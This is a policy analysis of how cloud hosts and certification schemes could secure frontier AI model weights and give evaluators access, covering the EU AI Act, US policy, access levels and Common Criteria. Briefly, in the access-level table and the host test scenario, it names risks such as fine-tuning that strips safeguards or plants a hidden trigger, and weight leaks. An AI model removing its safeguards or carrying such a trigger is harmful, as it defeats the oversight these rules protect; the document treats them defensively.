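The Code is more specific about outside testing. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model for systemic risk unless the model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the developer can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a loophole, since a developer that offers little time and strict confidentiality terms may well find nobody willing.

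The access evaluators should get can include the model's activations, its raw reasoning, its scores for each possible next token, and the version with the fewest safety measures. But the Code calls only for adequate or appropriate access, without defining either term. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, found no widely accepted definition of such access elsewhere.

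### The Commission's own right of access

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself in two situations: when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work rather than rely on evaluators picked by the developer, and the developer must give those experts access.

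*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets the European Commission ask for the model's weights, its source code, "the infrastructure used for hosting" it, and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission sets a deadline and can specify how fast the model must run during the evaluation. The developer must make sure that no technical "or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation.

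A host that refused to open its server room would be such a constraint, and the developer would be responsible for it. The regulation addresses the developer throughout and gives the Commission no corresponding right against a separate host. To be able to comply, a developer therefore needs a clause in its hosting contract requiring the host to admit the Commission's experts, preferably before the first request arrives.

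The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

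The AI Office has so far used its milder tools. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to its service desk in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how they protect the physical infrastructure, and how much access they give external evaluators. *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (Euractiv, 2026) adds that a developer risks a fine only if it also ignores a second request.

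By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had demanded access to a model under Article 92 or fined a developer under these rules. Four months is a short time, and staffing may limit future enforcement. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that fewer than a third of the office's staff work on AI safety.

The AI Office is also considering longer and deeper access. In November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* announced a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period, with employee-like access to staff and internal models. The open questions include how to resolve disputes over access and what evaluators may publish, both of which a certificate would also have to settle.

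### Can a security certificate count as compliance?

The AI Act connects security certificates to legal compliance in one place. Under Article 42, in the European Commission's current text, a high-risk AI system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

An AI system, in this sense, is an application built around a model. If the public authority in the example used its case-file summaries to decide who receives welfare benefits, its application would probably count as high-risk. A certificate for the application could then save its maker some work in proving that it is secure. A certificate for the host would help less, because it covers only the cloud service the application runs on.

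Article 42 covers high-risk systems and the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The developer's duties for the model itself come from Article 55, so Article 42 does not apply to them. Under Article 55, the presumption of conformity comes from meeting harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The developer could still submit its host's certificate as evidence that the physical infrastructure is adequately protected, but the Commission would be free to disagree.

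The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July but did not change this. It added a second shortcut to Article 42, for products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but again only for high-risk systems. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). Even the existing link between certificates and the Act will therefore have little practical effect for another year.

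A harmonised standard for Article 55 offers a better route. If it required developers to keep their weights with a host certified to a given level, the certificate would become part of the easiest way to comply.

### American access is voluntary on paper

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators, and cybersecurity researchers who use models to find flaws. US federal policy mostly concerns government access. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which federal agencies could see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's October analysis, the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

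The US government's testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Hurel and colleagues report that it has tested models before release and made voluntary testing agreements with developers. Developers can legally decline to sign these agreements. In 2025 the administration refocused the centre on national security, including the search for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models.

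A developer may still have reason to cooperate. Days after the order, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. If so, developers are under considerable pressure, but evaluators still have no published list of what they may see and no deadline by which they must receive it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

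State laws require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights. Before releasing a model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that none were. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template from a research organisation that tests frontier models, and it draws on both the California law and the EU Code. It includes a section on independent assessors, so a developer that follows it would go further than California requires.

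The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would create a binding duty, but for developers rather than cloud providers. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. They could not deploy a system without complying, and fines would start at $1 million a day.

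| Source | Who must give access | Who receives it | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Developer | The Commission and its experts | Fine, or restrictions on the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed | Evaluators the developer engages | Harder to show compliance with Article 55 |
| US order and testing agreements | Developers that agree | Federal agencies | No legal penalty, possible pressure elsewhere |
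| California's SB 53 | Nobody | The public receives a disclosure | Not applicable |
| Senate bill of 2025 | Developer | Department of Energy | Ban on deployment, daily fines |

### Three depths of access and their risks

How much a host has to provide depends on what the evaluator needs. Hurel and colleagues use three levels, which other researchers had proposed.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What it is good for | Examples of the risks |
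|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send queries and read the answers | Basic checks, finding weaknesses | Bypassing safeguards; training a copycat model on the answers |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see raw reasoning and token probabilities, and fine-tune the model | Drawing out abilities that ordinary queries miss | Fine-tuning that removes safeguards or plants a hidden trigger |
| AL3, "white-box" | Read and change the weights, and see training data and internal documents | Probably the most accurate assessment | Theft of the weights; an accidental leak |

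The report rates each type of access against seven security risks: theft, tampering, bypassed safeguards, rebuilding a model from knowledge of how its developer trained it, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the test is over. Permission to change the model's internals is the most dangerous type and sending queries is among the least dangerous, but every type carries some risk. The most relevant finding for a host is that access to the machines that run the model rates high for both stolen credentials and lingering access, because it is the hardest type to detect and revoke.

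Two incidents show that giving outsiders access to a model can expose it even when nobody breaks through the developer's main defences. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the complete weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. In April 2026, a contractor's access reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

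Hurel and colleagues then propose controls for each risk and assign every one to the developer, or to the developer and evaluator jointly, leaving hosts with no tasks. That works for a developer with its own data centre, but when the developer rents, some of the controls, such as hardware enclaves and environments that block copying, depend on machines that only the host can configure. The ratings are also only indicative. They come from three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, with funding from Google. They exclude testing by regulators, so they do not cover the Commission's powers under Article 92.

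### A test at the host's site

Suppose the Commission wants to know whether the example model could help carry out cyberattacks with its safeguards removed. It appoints two independent experts, who need AL3 access for four weeks. They can't work on the copy that serves the public authority, because retraining it would change the answers officials receive, and the experts might see case files. The developer therefore asks the host for separate machines.

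Meeting this request takes much more hardware than running the model. A server with eight AI chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold the terabyte of weights (stored at 16 bits each) and run the model. Retraining all the weights by the usual methods takes about eight times as much memory as storing them, or at least six such servers. If the host has no spare servers, the test has to wait, which leaves the developer less time to meet the Commission's deadline.

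The experts need two sets of credentials. The developer gives them accounts on the model, and the host gives them building passes and perhaps accounts on the machines. Each set should belong to a named person and expire automatically after four weeks. Someone also has to check both sets on the last day, because the developer can't see whether the host has closed the accounts it issued.

The test machines should have no connection to the authority's service or the internet, and the experts would have to analyse their data on site. If they recorded 100 layers of the model for 10 million tokens, at 20 kilobytes per layer per token, they would collect 20 terabytes, twenty times the size of the weights. Nobody could check by hand whether a file that size contained stolen weights. The experts should leave with only written findings and small tables that a second person has reviewed.

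By the end of the test, the experts have produced a version of the model without safeguards, which is more dangerous than the original. The host must delete this version and any copies its automatic backup system made.

Logging evaluators' sessions can improve security but compromise the evaluation's independence. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing these sessions, which could reveal a thief using an evaluator's stolen password. But a developer that reads the evaluators' queries learns what they are looking for and could adjust the model before the next test. The European Commission can therefore require the developer to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

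That power applies to the developer's logs. The host keeps its own, and a security certificate may oblige it to record every administrator session and give the results to its customers, including the developer. The developer could then see what the Commission did during an evaluation. One solution would be for the host to keep recording who entered, when, and how much data left, but store the contents of the Commission's sessions in an encrypted log to which only the Commission has the key. A certification scheme would have to permit this explicitly, or the host could fail its next assessment for withholding those contents from the developer.

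*Confidentiality.* The Commission must check the experts' security arrangements before appointing them. It must also consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, because that would exclude many of the best evaluators, who regularly work for developers. The experts must keep what they see confidential. If an expert came from outside the EU, the proposed sovereignty rules could restrict their access to a live service that contains customer data, but probably not to this separate copy.

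| Party | May it refuse? |
|---|---|
| Developer | No, once the Commission has validly demanded access. It may object to an expert's independence or ask for more time |
| Host | Yes, unless its contract with the developer obliges it to help |
| Public authority | It has no say over the separate copy, but could object to any use of its case files |
| Experts | Yes, for example if the access is too limited to support a conclusion |

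If the experts instead came from a private organisation under the Code, the developer could turn down one evaluator and choose another.

### A host that is able, or a host that must admit

To deal with the host's freedom to refuse, a certificate could require the host either to be ready for an evaluation or to admit evaluators whether or not the developer agrees.

A readiness clause might give the host 20 working days (an illustrative figure) from its customer's request to provide isolated machines that can run and retrain the customer's model, accounts that expire automatically, and a place to analyse data without exporting it. The case for placing this duty on the host is that it controls all of these things, while the developer often controls none. Certification would remove an excuse that a developer can truthfully give the Commission today, that its host has no suitable facilities. The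 same facilities would serve the Commission's experts, a private evaluator under the Code, or the American testing centre, so the scheme would not have to settle which of them is entitled to access.

Keeping a test area ready costs money, since the host has to keep servers free or be able to clear them quickly. A poorly run test area would also be another place from which to steal the weights. But the main objection is that it may go unused, because having one at the host doesn't make an unwilling developer grant access. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found large differences between developers, some of which gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

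A developer that controls access to its own model can exclude the evaluators most likely to find problems. The Commission can override a refusal, but only case by case and with a small staff. Under an admission clause, certified hosts could accept frontier models only from developers that admit evaluators chosen by a public authority. This would make testing routine and extend it to developers that never signed the Code. Since few companies can host a frontier model, a small number of certificates might be enough.

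The developer holds the accounts and often the encryption keys, so an evaluator admitted only by the host could not query the model. If the host had a way around the developer's controls, a thief could use it too, and the host would break the EUCS draft's rule that its staff need the customer's consent to read customer data.

The host could still enforce evaluators' access by contract, refusing to run a model whose developer turns them away. If the model is already in service, stopping it would cut off the public authority that uses it over a dispute in which the authority has no part. A host would also have a strong incentive to accept the developer's refusal as justified if the developer is its largest customer or if its parent company has invested in the developer.

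| Test | Readiness | Admission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal condition | Needs another law or contract to make the certificate necessary; a standard under Article 55 could supply one | The same, and probably new legislation to authorise the clause |
| Scope | Good for machines, rooms and the host's accounts | Poor unless host and developer are the same company |
| Checkable | Yes, by a drill with a test model | Partly; a refusal is easy to record, but "sufficient" access is disputed |
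| Assessor able to fail the host | Yes, if it has run such tests before | Doubtful, since it would have to judge a dispute between developer and evaluator |
| Sanction | Repeat the drill, then suspend the certificate | Stop hosting the model, which also hurts its users |

An admission clause would probably need new legislation because none of the Cybersecurity Act's security objectives covers it. The Commission's lawyers objected to sovereignty requirements in EUCS for the same reason. Readiness fits the Act better, because much of it is controlling outsiders' access to sensitive data, which is an ordinary security task.

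Readiness is therefore the better design for a hosting certificate, but the host should also have no right to turn away an evaluator whom the developer has admitted or the Commission has appointed. The duty to admit evaluators should stay in AI law, which can fine the company that controls access to the model.

An assessor could check the host's part once a year by bringing a harmless model of the same size and asking to test it. The host fails if an account still works the day after the drill ends or if the backup system has kept a copy of the model. The host can correct the fault and retake the test without interrupting anyone's service, so an authority would have fewer reasons to overlook a failure than if failing the host meant switching off a model.

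## Common Criteria: product certificates and the price of mutual recognition

An assessor who runs such a drill can see whether an account closes on time, but has to take much of the host's equipment on trust. The drill won't reveal a hidden flaw in the chip that stores the encryption keys, for example. Governments have certified equipment of this kind since about 2000 under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. No cloud scheme has such a long public record. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5,000 Common Criteria certificates. Governments also agreed to accept one another's certificates, but in 2014 they narrowed what they would accept.

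### How an evaluation works

A vendor that wants a certificate first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist, the conditions in which customers will use it, and its security functions. The vendor gives the target and supporting evidence to a private laboratory. As *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains, the laboratory checks the evidence against the target, then does its own testing and vulnerability analysis. A national certification body, usually part of the government, licenses the laboratory, reads its report, and decides whether to issue the certificate.

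The vendor can write its security target from scratch or base it on a protection profile, a template for a class of products such as smart cards or firewalls. Governments and large buyers write many of these profiles, often with help from vendors. A profile specifies the threats and required functions in advance, so competing products face the same requirements.

ISO publishes the standard as ISO/IEC 15408, which defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs).

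| Level | Official name | Attacker assumed in the vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | High |
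| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

The evaluation assurance level (EAL) measures how thoroughly the laboratory checks the product's claims, so a device with two security functions can reach a higher level than one with twenty. Vendors can also add a single stricter component from a higher level. Makers of security chips often do this with the vulnerability analysis, so the laboratory may have tested a chip certified at EAL4 against an attacker with "high" attack potential.

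Even that attacker is a laboratory team with good equipment and a limited budget, whereas the SL5 standard assumes 1,000 experts working for years. Janovsky and colleagues write that an evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that the highest levels require mathematical verification of the specification but not of the finished program.

### A camera on a network without attackers

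In 2018, Norway's certification body certified 35 network camera models made by the Chinese company Hikvision. Hikvision (2018) wrote its own security target, chose EAL2 with an added requirement for handling reported flaws, and did not follow a protection profile.

The target assumes that the cameras are on a local network that is "totally isolated" from the internet and all other networks, and that "attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". It lists someone who intercepts the video and alters it on the way to the recorder as a threat that the cameras should resist, but the assumptions exclude nearly everyone who could do that. Customers also had to disable email, file transfer and several other services, which the laboratory did not evaluate.

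Janovsky and colleagues conclude that the laboratory probably didn't test the network interface. That may be a little harsh, since the target includes password rules and encrypted connections for administrators. But the laboratory had little reason to attack the cameras as a stranger on the internet would, even though many customers leave their cameras exposed to the internet. The security company Rapid7 reported about 3 million internet-facing Hikvision devices when it analyzed a serious flaw that Hikvision disclosed in 2021. That figure covers all Hikvision devices and does not show that the flaw affected the certified models.

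The certificate was therefore true but gave little useful information to a customer with an internet connection. A buyer could have discovered this by reading the public security target, but not by looking only for "EAL2". In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro similarly criticised Microsoft's certificate for Windows 2000 because the evaluation assumed well-managed users with no hostile intentions.

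The maker of an AI server could write the same kind of security target, with trustworthy administrators and an isolated management network as assumptions. The evaluation would then leave out insiders who copy the weights and intruders who enter through the baseboard management controller. Governments that buy AI services could prevent this by writing a protection profile that doesn't allow those assumptions.

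### Why recognition fell from EAL4 to EAL2

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a vendor doesn't have to repeat an evaluation in every country. If an evaluation costs $300,000 and the vendor sells to governments in ten countries, recognition could save it $2.7 million (the figures are illustrative). Cyprus became the 36th participant in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Many participants only accept certificates, while 18 also issued them in March 2023.

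The original arrangement, from 2000, covered certificates up to EAL4. Its replacement took effect in September 2014, and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, explains the new limits in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. Participants fully recognise an evaluation that strictly follows a collaborative protection profile, which governments, vendors and laboratories develop together. For other products, they recognise the evaluation only up to EAL2, plus the vendor's procedures for fixing flaws. A French agency can still certify a chip at EAL5, but if the evaluation doesn't follow such a profile, an American buyer need only treat it as EAL2.

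The argument for the change is that it makes evaluations comparable. Under the old rules, two firewalls could both hold an EAL4 certificate even if one vendor had assumed a hostile internet and the other a low-risk office network. Under a shared profile, both products are evaluated against the same threats, and supporting documents specify which tests laboratories should run. In the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all participating nations agreed that this would help to produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". Governments could also name the same profile in their tenders, and they would depend less on a foreign laboratory's judgement because the tests would leave less room for it.

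Two nations nevertheless objected to the EAL2 limit. The committee did not publish their reasons, but the change has some clear drawbacks. A standard set of tests covers only the weaknesses its writers thought of, and a skilled attacker looks for others. EAL4 also requires the laboratory to examine source code, which EAL2 does not. A shared profile may require even less than EAL2. Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* lists a profile for unlocking devices by fingerprint or face at EAL1.

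Shared profiles also take a long time to write. One group works on "dedicated security components", the parts of a device that protect its keys and other secrets. It published a first draft for comment in December 2016 and a finished profile in September 2020, and was still consulting on the second version in September 2024. Several generations of AI chips came out in that time. Vendors in these groups have good reason to oppose any requirement that their current products don't meet. That opposition would be a problem for some of the SL5 standard's chip requirements.

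For model weights, a shared profile is still probably more useful than a higher assurance level, because a deep evaluation helps little if the vendor's assumptions exclude the relevant attackers. But a shared profile at EAL1 or EAL2 covers only basic attackers, and intelligence services target weights, so weights need a shared profile with more demanding requirements.

### Europe's deeper arrangement

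A smaller group of European governments had combined the two for a few kinds of product. Under the SOG-IS agreement, they recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4 in general, and up to EAL7 for smart cards, similar chips and certain tamper-resistant devices. Only a few countries could issue certificates at these higher levels, after showing that their laboratories and certifiers were competent. The participants also shared detailed guidance on attack methods. This seems to have worked because the group was small and the products were similar. The same approach would be much harder with 36 participants and every kind of IT product.

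*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* created a successor, the EUCC, under the Cybersecurity Act. An EUCC certificate is either "substantial" or "high", depending on the depth of the vulnerability analysis, and every member state must recognise it. The maker of a key-storage chip can therefore sell it throughout the EU after one demanding evaluation, though recognition elsewhere may be limited to EAL2.

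The EUCC took 57 months from initiation to adoption, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It took that long even though European laboratories had already used Common Criteria for about two decades and nobody was trying to exclude American companies from the top level. The dispute over sovereignty therefore can't explain all of the delay to the cloud scheme. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reported that the EUCC was still the only EU-wide scheme formally adopted.

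### Flaws in certified chips

Security chips receive some of the most thorough evaluations under Common Criteria, but researchers have still found serious flaws in them. In 2017 they disclosed ROCA, a weakness in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated certain encryption keys. An attacker could work out a chip's private key from its public key without physical access to the chip.

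The ROCA flaw spread because vendors build certified products out of other certified products. Janovsky and colleagues linked it directly to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those. A reference gives a product's owner reason to check for the flaw, though it doesn't prove that the product was vulnerable.

These linked certificates were little help to Estonia, which used affected chips in its national identity cards. In June 2017 all EU member states received an Austrian company's incident report, which named two certified card products but not the company that had made their chips. Estonia's cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty software library, so tracing the certificates in the report would not have led to Estonia's cards. The government learned of the problem in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online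 with those cards.

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, described another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software that had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations with the most demanding kinds of vulnerability analysis. To extract a key, an attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to the chip, expensive equipment and considerable skill. Roche therefore advised people to keep using the affected login keys, because they still protect against stolen passwords, which are a much more common problem.

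A host has more reason to worry about physical access, because its own technicians have it. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists older versions of the YubiHSM 2 among the affected devices. The YubiHSM 2 is a small hardware security module, which stores keys and uses them on request. A host might use a module of this type to guard the key to the weights.

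The figure of 80 evaluations overstates how badly the laboratories performed, because the evaluations were not independent attempts to find the flaw. Infineon reused its software from chip to chip, and Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product. A second laboratory starting afresh might have had a better chance. Nobody publishes a count of the flaws that laboratories find and vendors fix before certification, so the laboratories' misses are more visible to the public than their successes.

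### Do higher levels mean fewer vulnerabilities?

To look beyond the famous cases, Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that downloads the public documents for every certificate (1,631 active and 3,725 archived at the time) and matches the names and versions of certified products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They checked a sample of the matches by hand and found that 89% were correct.

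The study found at least one known vulnerability for 362 products, or about 7% of the certificates. This is a minimum, because the software could match only 684 certificates with a product in the vulnerability database. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share is probably too high for certified products in general, since a product often enters the database when somebody reports a flaw in it.

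Products with higher EALs did not have noticeably fewer vulnerabilities. The correlation was −0.02, on a scale where −1 would mean a higher level always went with fewer flaws. The vulnerabilities in higher-EAL products were somewhat less severe on average, with a correlation of −0.28 for the EAL and −0.34 for the depth of the vulnerability analysis. Janovsky and colleagues call these severity correlations strong, which seems to overstate them. The products that vendors submit for deep evaluation may also differ from the rest in ways that make severe flaws less likely. Smart cards are not in this comparison because their makers seldom report flaws to the database.

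The study also looked at 25 certificate updates for products found to have a vulnerability. One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it disabled. Another took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product but gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

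The overall evidence for deeper evaluation is therefore modest but positive. It supports asking for a demanding vulnerability analysis of the components that protect model weights, but not treating a high EAL as proof that they are safe.

### Paying the examiner, and certifying half the machine

Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace failures of this kind partly to incentives. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so it will look for one that asks fewer questions or works faster. Governments try to counter this by issuing the certificates themselves and threatening to revoke the licences of poor laboratories. The researchers knew of no case in which a government had revoked a licence, and laboratories with high standards complained to them about losing business.

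One payment terminal was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but Murdoch and colleagues showed that a criminal could capture customers' PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside. When they asked which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, they got no answer. It turned out that a licensed laboratory had evaluated it for a British banking association, which called such terminals "evaluated", but no government body had certified the result. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency then responsible for Common Criteria in the UK, seemed uninterested in protecting the Common Criteria name.

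A second example is IBM's 4758 security module, which had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for encryption equipment. Its casing could detect drilling, temperature changes and X-rays. Banks ran software on the module that was supposed to stop any one person from extracting the most sensitive keys. The evaluation did not cover that software, and researchers found a way for one person to extract the keys through a series of permitted commands. A host could make the same mistake with dual authorisation for model weights if it bought a certified module and then ran uncertified software on it to count the approvals.

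Murdoch and colleagues take their main remedies from a 1970 report to the US Defense Department, which proposed three kinds of certification, including design and installation certification. Design certification assesses whether a product can provide the security its maker claims. Installation certification assesses whether the product is working at the customer's site, with suitable procedures and staff. Common Criteria provides only design certification. Most of the article's cases come from banking, and it predates the 2014 change, but that change did not add installation certification.

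### What product certificates could do for the weights

The host in the running example can store the terabyte of weights encrypted under a 32-byte key. Protecting the stored weights then mostly means protecting the key, a small task of the kind Common Criteria suits best. Protecting the weights while the model runs is harder and depends on the processors and AI chips.

| Product | What an evaluation could establish | What remains for the host |
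|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Nobody can read the key out, even with the device in hand | Deciding who may ask the module to use the key |
| Server processor with confidential computing | The operator's software cannot read protected memory | Making sure the model service runs in protected memory |
| AI accelerator | It isolates its memory, proves which firmware it runs and rejects unsigned firmware | Limiting how much data leaves the machine |

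Certificates are fairly common for the first kind of product. Thales, Utimaco and Entrust, among others, have obtained them for hardware security modules. STMicroelectronics and Infineon have obtained them for trusted platform modules, small chips that help a computer check its software when it starts.

There is much less existing work to draw on for the chips that run the model. None of the new profiles that Common Criteria announced from 2017 to 2025 is for AI accelerators or confidential computing; they cover products such as printers, databases and encrypted drives. An accelerator maker could write its own security target, but recognition would then stop at EAL2, and the buyer would have to read the target's assumptions closely. The chip tests in the SL5 standard would be a good start for a shared profile. If work moved at the pace of the group on security components, a profile begun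 today would be ready in late 2030.

Frequent updates are a further problem, because a certificate covers one version of a product. A host that installs a security update may end up running an uncertified version, but waiting for a new certificate leaves it exposed to a known flaw. The CC in the Cloud Technical Work Group's *CC in the Cloud ESR* (2022) noted that Common Criteria had no accepted method for products that run in a cloud, and that its evaluations reflect "a static point in time". The group has since published two versions of its guidance, the latest in March 2025. A regulator that required certified chips should at least let hosts install urgent updates first and have them evaluated afterwards.

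### Staff, logs and evaluators

A product evaluation has to make assumptions about the product's users. Hikvision assumed a trustworthy administrator who follows the manual. A maker of security modules has to assume that at least some of the people who hold the access cards are honest, because no laboratory can test the staff of customers who haven't bought the product yet. Vetting the staff and checking that two of them approve each export can only happen at the host.

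Common Criteria can handle part of logging better than the cloud schemes. Hikvision's security target lists the events that a camera must record: logins and logouts, failed attempts, changes to user accounts and permissions, and firmware updates. A laboratory can trigger each event and check that the camera records it. Neither the EUCS draft nor FedRAMP's new indicators are as specific. A profile for AI servers could require a log entry every time a program reads the weight files, and a laboratory could test this in an afternoon. But the cameras store their logs on a memory card, and the target doesn't require anyone to read them or keep them for a set period. Retention and review depend on the product's owner, so those requirements belong in a certificate for the host.

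Evaluation access depends even less on the product. A certified server could offer accounts that expire automatically and cannot export files, but the developer and the host would still decide who gets an account.

### Common Criteria under the five tests

No law makes a Common Criteria certificate a general condition for hosting a frontier model. Governments require such certificates for some of their own purchases, and US policy requires evaluated products in many national security systems. Section 1513 calls for comparable protection for the most capable AI that the Pentagon buys, which could bring product certificates into those contracts. British experience suggests that demand is weak without such a requirement. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing certificates in 2019, citing limited demand from buyers and vendors and the "diminishing" relevance of evaluating individual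 products. It still accepts certificates from other countries.

The scope of a Common Criteria certificate suits a key-storage module well but a data centre poorly. A hosting scheme could therefore require certified modules and leave the assessor to check how the host has installed them. The assessor would need to check the installation against each assumption in the module's security target. For example, if the target assumes an isolated management network, the assessor should look for cables connecting that network to others.

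Requirements are easy to check when they come from a shared profile with prescribed tests. Requirements written by the vendor are less useful, even if two laboratories would agree on the result, because both would test only what the vendor chose.

Under Common Criteria, a paid laboratory evaluates the product, but a national body decides whether to certify it. The scheme is therefore better placed to fail a product than those in which the assessor makes the final decision. It is hard to tell how often products fail, since the public lists show those that passed. Laboratories also keep much of their method confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat an evaluation to check whether it was too lenient.

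Sanctions are the weakest part of Common Criteria. Certificates now leave the main list after five years, regardless of the product's quality. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal. Only two of those products had a known vulnerability, so security flaws seem to explain few of the withdrawals. The certification bodies do not publish their reasons. If a body did withdraw a flawed AI chip's certificate, the maker would lose future sales, but a host that had already installed 10,000 of the chips would probably keep running them.

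## How lobbying, weak common standards and mutual recognition wear requirements down

In most of the seven cases, requirements lost force long before any authority had to decide whether to withdraw a certificate. Lobbying defeated some, and others may have lost their detail when negotiators looked for wording everyone could accept. Mutual recognition can weaken a requirement even if its wording stays the same, because a host can get its certificate from a more lenient authority. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

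| Case | What gave way | Likeliest cause | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUCS | The top tier, with its sovereignty requirements | Pressure from governments and companies | The Cybersecurity Act may not have allowed that tier |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Nothing yet | None | None |
| FedRAMP | The reviewers' refusal to approve GCC High | Pressure from Microsoft and an agency that used the service | Moving the agencies elsewhere was costly and risky |
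| AI Diffusion Rule | The whole rule | Protests from industry and allied governments | A new administration had other priorities |
| AI data centre standards | Outside checks under CMMC, the Pentagon scheme they may build on | Pressure from contractors | Many contractors were not ready |
| Evaluation access | A definition of "adequate" access | Possibly compromise wording | Experts have no agreed definition either |
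| Common Criteria | Full recognition up to EAL4 | The difficulty of trusting many countries' evaluations | Governments wanted comparable results |

Every outcome has a second plausible explanation, so the cases alone can't show how strong each mechanism is. Economic models and one good field experiment help show this.

### Lobbying

A safety rule often costs a few companies a lot and benefits many people a little. Suppose a requirement to secure model weights would cost three hosts €100 million each per year and prevent thefts that would cost 50 million people €10 each per year. The rule would be worth having, because it would save €500 million a year at a cost of €300 million. But each host has reason to spend millions opposing it, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save €10. Weight security is especially easy to neglect because people don't see the thefts it prevents, and some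 of those it protects live in other countries.

This reasoning fits some of the cases better than others. The EUCS sovereignty requirements would have cost American hosts a great deal and helped their European competitors, so both sides lobbied hard. No such group pushed for stricter logging rules in the scheme, and the missing retention period was never added. In the GCC High case, a refusal would also have fallen heavily on one part of the government, the Justice Department, which would have had to move its own systems. The Diffusion Rule placed concentrated burdens on both cloud companies and the countries left off its list, but an incoming administration might have dropped it without hearing from either. There is little sign so far of lobbying against a duty for hosts to admit evaluators, probably because no scheme has proposed one.

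Lobbying can also remove a bad requirement. One test is whether dropping the requirement makes it easier to steal weights, lose logs or keep testers out. By that test, the opponents of the EUCS rule on global headquarters probably did little harm, apart from the years of delay. The end of the Diffusion Rule was worse, because its security conditions disappeared along with the disputed chip limits and list of countries. A regulator that expects a fight over market access would do better to put weight security in a separate text.

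### South Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program

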